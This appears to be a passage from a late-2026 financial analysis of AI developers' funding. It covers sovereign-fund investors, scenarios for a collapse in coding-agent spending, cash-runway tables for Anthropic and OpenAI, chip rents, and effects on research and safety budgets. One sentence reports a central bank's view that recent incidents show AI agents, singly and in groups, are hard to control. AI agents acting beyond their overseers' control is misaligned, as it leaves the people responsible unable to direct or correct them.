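The Singaporean funds appear to invest mainly for financial returns. GIC manages part of the country's foreign reserves, and its purchases of Anthropic shares look like those of any large investor buying into a fast-growing company. Its small investment in Reflection is riskier but fits the same approach.

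The Gulf funds also have strategic motives. They want their countries to earn money from something other than oil and gas, and to gain data centres, advanced chips and good relations with the American government, which controls chip exports. MGX, which Abu Dhabi created in 2024 to invest in AI, is also a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Humain agreed with xAI to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia a few months before it invested. An investor with these goals may accept a high valuation or long losses because part of its return is data centres and chips in its own country. This might explain why investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading OpenAI's round in October 2026 while others were cutting back, though they may also simply have thought the shares were worth the price.

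Political concerns can limit which strategic investors a developer accepts. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi investors in the 2024 share sale on national-security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf despite misgivings about enriching authoritarian governments. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in the previous quarter, but the company still did not expect customers to pay for everything.

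States can also support a laboratory by becoming its customers. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection has deals with several American government agencies. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) argues that there is a market among Western governments and companies that cannot or will not use Chinese models. Public spending programmes are mostly too small to support a frontier developer. S&P Global puts South Korea's programme for national AI champions at $390 million and India's AI mission at $1.25 billion, enough to pay for about 11 and 35 days of Anthropic's development compute, respectively.

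### Has a sovereign fund carried a developer without revenue?

xAI is the nearest case. When MGX and the Qatari and Omani funds joined its $6 billion round in December 2024, xAI had little revenue and no corporate parent but already operated one of the world's largest AI clusters. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company was burning about $1 billion a month and expected only $500 million of revenue that year. Sovereign funds therefore helped pay for frontier-scale research that customers were not funding.

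American venture firms and asset managers invested in xAI in the same round as the funds, and every investor knew that Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, was backing the company. Humain's $3 billion in January 2026 would have covered three months of spending at the earlier rate. SpaceX took over xAI the following month and has paid for it since, so the funds never had to decide whether to support it for years without revenue.

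The other examples are smaller or further from the frontier. GIC invested in Reflection a year before the company released a model, but it was one of a dozen investors in a $2 billion round. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax's listing. Albania's government put $10 million, half a percent of the round, into Thinking Machines, whose founder was born in Albania. OpenAI and Anthropic already had substantial sales when sovereign funds invested in them, and OpenAI also had Microsoft's support.

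No sovereign fund has yet paid for most of a frontier developer's research while customers paid for little of it, although one could afford to. Amodei estimated in his memo that $100 billion or more of capital was available in the Middle East. At Anthropic's pace in early 2026, $100 billion would pay for more than seven years of development compute, but it would cover less than one year of Anthropic's contracts from late 2027, which require an average of $117 billion a year.

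## What a collapse in coding spending would change

Business spending on AI models was still rising in November 2026, though much more slowly than in October. A collapse in spending on coding agents is therefore hypothetical, and its effects would depend on the cause. Depending on that cause, AI developers could have idle computers or be doing more work for less money.

### Four possible causes

| Cause | Customers' use of the developer's agents | Effect on the developer, besides lost revenue |
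|---|---|---|
| Price war | Rises | Higher serving costs |
| Budget cuts | Falls | Spare chips |
| Move to cheap open models | Falls, though use of agents in general holds up | Spare chips and stronger low-cost rivals |
| Serious incident or legal restriction | Falls suddenly, at one developer or at all of them | Possible limits on development itself |

The evidence is strongest for a price war. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic cutting prices to compete for market share, so that usage surged while spending slowed. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid use of large models rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%. Spending grew 8%, compared with 40% in October. With the same rise in use, a 44% price fall would have left spending flat.

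Researchers would lose more from a price war than from customer budget cuts that reduced revenue by the same amount. Suppose Anthropic earns $48 billion a year from coding and spends 15% of that, or $7.2 billion, on serving customers. If prices fall by 60% and usage rises by a quarter, revenue halves and the serving bill rises to $9 billion. If customers instead halve their usage at the old prices, revenue also halves, but the serving bill falls to $3.6 billion. Researchers could otherwise use the $5.4 billion difference in computing each year.

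Anthropic's margins may already show some of this pressure. Kahn reports that in October the company said it earned more than $2 for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, and warned that price cuts could change that. In the third quarter it earned about $1.70 per dollar, although expensive short-term computing explains part of the decline.

The signs of budget cuts are weaker. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that some organisations had pulled back from Claude Code because of usage charges, and advises buyers to resist long contracts. Williams raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is near saturation. However, Anthropic's existing customers had greatly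 increased their spending by September. Ramp also sees only its own customers' spending, and slower growth does not mean that spending fell.

Kharazian also said that businesses can get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model, which suggests they may turn to open models as well as spend less. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price in Ramp's data had fallen 41% between March and September. That average falls both when developers cut prices and when customers switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. However, PitchBook notes that many customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, which makes it harder to replace than one would expect from a model's benchmark lead.

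A serious incident or a new law could cut spending within days. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents show how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. Spending kept growing despite such incidents, Anthropic's withdrawal of its strongest models in June, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but that growth is weak evidence of what would happen after a sudden ban. Investors would probably leave at the same time as customers.

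### Unsold servers and falling chip rents

Chip rents should fall if developers are running out of profitable work for their machines, and some did fall in late November. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rent for smaller clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so the cut mainly removed the premium SpaceX charged smaller customers.

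Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour each, below the market rate of $6.53. At that price they would bring in $2.2 billion a year, less than 6% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic may have given up the old chips because it was moving to newer ones.

| Nvidia chip | Change in market rent by late November |
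|---|---|
| B300 | Down 24% since mid-October |
| H200 | Down 16% since early November |
| B200 | Down about 9% since early November, but up 48% since late August |

The reports of surplus capacity are harder to assess. Two articles in The Information describe it: *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* covers equipment that sellers could not sell, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* covers start-ups trying to rent out spare servers. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, relays a claim that prices for some long leases fell 30% to 40% within weeks, but also cites TechCrunch's observation that published rental indexes had held fairly steady. Those indexes mostly cover specialist rental companies and miss much of what the largest clouds do.

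Growing supply can lower chip rents even if demand doesn't fall. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which frees some of those chips for American customers. Chips can also sit idle because something else is in short supply. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was receiving Nvidia equipment for sites that had no electricity.

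This evidence fits an easing of an extreme shortage better than a collapse in demand. Customers were using far more AI in November than in October, and rents for the B200 were still well above their summer level. It would be more worrying if rents kept falling and usage stopped growing.

### If coding spending halved for two years

The scenario below shows how long Anthropic could pay its bills if coding customers halved their spending. It rests on these assumptions:

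- **Revenue before the fall:** $80 billion a year, which is Sacra's estimate of the run rate at the end of October. Anthropic left this figure blank in the filing that Rijo describes.
- **The fall:** coding revenue halves at once and stays there for two years, while other revenue stays flat.
- **Computing:** Anthropic pays only for what it has already signed. Based on Ward's totals, that is $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year after that.
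- **Other costs:** $22 billion a year, the third-quarter pace without the donation charge.
- **Cash:** $249.5 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic (2026) announced that its listing had raised another $91.6 billion and the sale to strategic partners $26.0 billion, before fees.
- **Financing:** nobody supplies new capital or renegotiates a contract.

The cash balance and the payment schedule both start in October 2026, so the first year runs from then to September 2027. The listing raised more than first reported because the banks used their option to buy 147 million extra shares.

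| Coding's share of revenue | No fall | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding revenue before the fall | – | $32bn | $48bn | $64bn |
| Revenue lost per year | $0 | $16bn | $24bn | $32bn |
| Revenue left | $80bn | $64bn | $56bn | $48bn |
| Cash gap, first year | $13bn | $29bn | $37bn | $45bn |
| Cash gap, second year | $59bn | $75bn | $83bn | $91bn |
| Cash left after two years | $178bn | $146bn | $130bn | $114bn |
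| Cash runs out, if revenue never recovers | After 2030 | Sept 2030 | Apr 2030 | End of 2029 |

Anthropic would survive the two years in every case, even at a coding share of 80%, which is probably too high. Without the $117.6 billion it raised by selling shares in November, it would run out of cash in the 80% case in September 2028, just before the two years ended.

Flat revenue would hurt Anthropic more than a collapse in coding spending. Anthropic needs revenue growth to meet its contracts, and if revenue stayed flat, it would be $59 billion short in the second year. Halving coding revenue would add at most $32 billion to that shortfall.

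Some of the assumptions are too harsh. Anthropic would pay less commission to cloud companies if it sold less, and it pays part of its staff costs in shares rather than cash. It could also leave SpaceX with 90 days' notice, which would save $15 billion a year under the original terms. PitchBook estimated in June that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but Anthropic would not need to replace all the capacity if it had spare machines.

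Other assumptions are too optimistic. Run-rate revenue is not cash, and Anthropic expects to pay at least another $150 billion under contracts without fixed prices. Customers who cut coding budgets might also cut their other AI spending.

Anthropic's researchers could have more computing in this scenario than they have now. Serving $56 billion of sales at 15 cents of computing per dollar would take about $8 billion of the $70.7 billion of capacity due in the first year. That would leave about $62 billion, well above the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Some of the machines could arrive late, and a price war would leave fewer of them free. But leaving machines idle would save Anthropic little money, so it would have good reason to use them for research or rent them out.

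OpenAI has less room to absorb a drop in coding revenue because it was already losing money quickly. Its annual revenue run rate in September was nearly $50 billion, but coding's share is unknown. Halving coding revenue would cost OpenAI about $5 billion a year if coding made up 20% of the total, or about $12.5 billion if it made up 50%.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) forecasts a burn of $40 billion for 2027. At that rate, OpenAI's $130 billion would last about 3.3 years. It would last 2.9 years with the smaller loss and 2.5 years with the larger one. The first $11 billion of OpenAI's autumn round roughly covers its burn in the last quarter of 2026, so $130 billion is a fair starting point for 2027. If that total includes the $35 billion that Amazon promised on conditions, and that money doesn't arrive, OpenAI would have only 1.8 years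 with the larger loss.

The $40 billion forecast presumably depends on higher sales, and OpenAI overshot its forecast for 2026. If its other revenue also fell $30 billion short of plan, the money would last about 19 months after the larger loss. OpenAI would then have to raise capital during the collapse.

### Investors, lenders and suppliers

Investors would lower Anthropic's valuation long before its cash ran out. In the 60% case, the company would be worth $1.1 trillion only if investors still paid 20 times its $56 billion of revenue, and they had paid that multiple because they expected growth. In its pessimistic case, written in June, PitchBook valued Anthropic at between $180 billion and $290 billion, even though it assumed revenue of at least $150 billion in 2030. At a valuation of $300 billion, raising $50 billion would mean selling a sixth of the company, compared with 3% at the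 listing price.

Investors were already nervous. Anthropic's shares closed below their listing price on November 24, according to a report in The Information that Parekh quotes, and shares in the AI-cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius each fell 11% that day.

Debt would become more expensive too. Guarantors might refuse new deals, and borrowing without a guarantor could cost up to 2.75 percentage points more, or $2.75 billion a year on every $100 billion borrowed. Lenders would not fund some projects at any reasonable rate.

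Losses could spread because the companies that supply AI developers have also borrowed heavily. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud and technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. It expects financing needs to grow in 2027 and warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

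Because of that last condition, the warning applies even if Anthropic never misses a payment. Lenders would ask who would rent the data centres after the current contracts end, and they could stop financing new data centres. If Anthropic did default, Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee on the chip lease, putting its own lenders at risk, and SpaceX would lose a major tenant.

Markets went through a partial test in November, when the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Some hedge funds sold assets to repay loans, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited. It also warned that a more severe shock could force investors to sell government bonds. The November fall partly reversed within days, which made it much easier to absorb than missed rent on half-finished buildings would be.

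Suppliers would have reason to renegotiate if a developer were close to default. If market rents had fallen by 40%, a cloud company that took its chips back could earn only 60 cents for each dollar in the old contract, so it would be better off accepting any discount smaller than 40%. A 30% cut in computing payments would save Anthropic about $35 billion in the second year, or more than two-fifths of the gap in the 60% case. But suppliers would have little reason to offer that cut while Anthropic still held more than $100 billion in cash.

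Cheaper chips would help developers that still had money and were bound by few long contracts. If rents fell by 30%, a developer could rent 43% more machines on the same budget. A small laboratory renting by the month would benefit almost at once. Anthropic would gain less because it has fixed many of the prices it pays years ahead.

Governments might step in if a failure threatened the wider financial system or let a foreign competitor take the lead. In August 2025 the American government bought a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. That amount would cover Anthropic's second-year gap in the 60% case for less than six weeks. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to shocks. They could more easily buy AI services, guarantee loans or protect lenders than cover such a gap. Protecting lenders would keep data centres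 open but might not pay for any research.

### What developers would cut first

Developers would first cut what they could cancel quickly. Anthropic could let many of its short-term computing contracts lapse, delay new orders, hire fewer people and buy fewer companies. These cuts would not immediately stop work on the next model, but fewer orders in 2027 would mean less computing capacity around 2029.

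Developers would probably next cut research with no clear product, along with products that use many chips and bring in little revenue. OpenAI closed its video app Sora when it was not short of money, so it would be more likely to make similar choices if it were. Developers could also run fewer experiments for each model, which would save computing power now but make later models worse, and customers would not see the difference for a year.

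Products aimed at outside programmers could lose staff if customers left for good. In a price war, AI developers would instead put more people on making agents cheaper to run. Forrester already expected Anthropic, after going public, to favour cost efficiency over new capabilities in Claude Code.

Agents that AI developers use for their own research would be among the last things they cut. Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on these agents. An internal coding agent also becomes cheaper to run during a collapse, because it can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. And if managers want to save on salaries, they need agents that can do more of the work.

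Losing outside customers would still make internal agents worse in some respects. Customers bring old code, strange bugs and unusual requirements that an AI developer's own engineers rarely see. Agents for AI research could keep improving while those for ordinary business software improved more slowly.

### The telecom bust and the 1990s research boom

Telephone and network companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. The Singaporean company ST Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. The cables kept carrying traffic, and the new owners could charge less because they had not paid the full cost of building them.

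Data centres would probably stay in use in the same way, but the chips inside them age much faster than fibre. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, while Anthropic leases its chips for five years and was already giving up H200s from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. A buyer in 2029 could therefore get a cheap building with a good power connection, but would soon have to spend heavily on new chips.

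Development suffered more than the networks did. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, had lent customers money to buy its products, much as AI suppliers now invest in the developers that buy from them. By 2003 Lucent had about 35,000 employees, down from more than 100,000 in 2000, partly because it had spun off some divisions.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied whether the money available to technology companies drove the rise and fall of American research spending around 2000. Company-funded research rose from about 1.4% of American output in 1994 to 1.9% in 2000, then fell back to about 1.7%. Over the same period, the cash flow of listed high-tech companies more than doubled and then collapsed. Their share issues rose from $24 billion in 1998 to $86 billion in 2000, then dropped 62% the next year.

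Brown and colleagues followed 1,347 listed companies in seven high-tech industries, including software, computers and drugs, from 1990 to 2004. They estimated how each company's research spending moved with its cash flow and share issues, after allowing for its past research and sales. Both sources had large and statistically significant effects at young companies (those listed for no more than 15 years) and effects close to zero at mature ones. They concluded that changes in the supply of money to young companies could explain about three-quarters of the boom in research and its later decline.

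The comparison with mature companies helps separate the effect of money from the effect of better prospects. If better prospects alone had driven the boom, older companies in the same industries should also have responded. The comparison is not conclusive, because young internet and biotech companies may have had opportunities that older companies lacked, and investors may have recognised those opportunities.

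Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the young companies in this study, and Google and Meta resemble the mature ones. On that basis, a collapse would reduce research most at the specialist developers. But Anthropic holds far more cash than a typical young company did in 2000. Williams notes that at the end of June, before Anthropic's share sale, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more. In *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (2011), Brown and Petersen found that young companies used their savings to avoid about three-quarters of the swings in research spending that the boom and bust in share issues would have caused. Anthropic's cash would delay the effect of a collapse by several years, but it would not permanently replace investors' money.

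### The pace of development

A two-year fall in coding revenue would probably have little effect on the pace of development in 2027, but could slow it considerably from 2029. In the first year, developers would still have cash, as well as machines they had already paid for or promised to pay for. The main loss would come from orders they did not place. Epoch AI finds that compute spending has been growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's existing contracts would raise its spending about threefold by the end of the decade, so without new orders its spending would take several years to grow as much as it recently has in one.

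The slowdown would be mildest after a price war in which usage kept rising, because investors could see strong demand and hope that prices would recover. It would be more severe if customers decided that agents were not worth using. A legal limit on training could slow development immediately, however much money developers had. Faster research methods could offset some of the slowdown, particularly if internal agents kept improving and developers had spare chips to run them.

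### Which developers would lead

Google would be the most likely to gain. It has advertising income and its own chips, and its coding agents are close to the best. But it would lose cloud revenue from Anthropic, and it already needs outside capital. Anthropic would enter the collapse with almost twice as much cash as OpenAI and much smaller losses, so it would probably stay near the front for two or three years even though it depends more on coding. OpenAI would have to cut spending sooner unless its investors made an exception for it.

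Small laboratories could rent chips more cheaply but would find it harder to raise money, and larger companies would probably absorb several of them. Chinese developers depend less on American coding customers and could gain ground if the leaders slowed. They would gain less if export rules kept them from getting cheap American chips, or if they still relied on the leaders' models for ideas and training data. An incident at a single company would have a simpler effect, because most of its customers could move to a rival within weeks.

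### Safety spending

The effect on safety spending is the hardest to judge, because developers do not publish comparable safety budgets. Safety research uses the same chips and many of the same skills as other research, so cheap spare computing would help it. But managers looking for savings might cut long-term safety work, as they might any research that brings in no revenue. They would find it harder to cut testing and monitoring, because business customers and governments expect both before they allow agents into important systems.

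Of the possible causes of a collapse, a price war would probably be the worst for safety, because every developer would have thinner margins and a reason to release models before its rivals did. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Lower revenue would make a company even less willing to slow down alone. After a serious incident, courts and customers would demand more safety work, and spending on it could rise while other budgets fell. Developers that protected their internal agents from budget cuts would also have to pay for safety measures, such as the further safeguards in Anthropic's rules. Those safeguards would compete for money with the research they are meant to make safe, when investors wanted lower losses.
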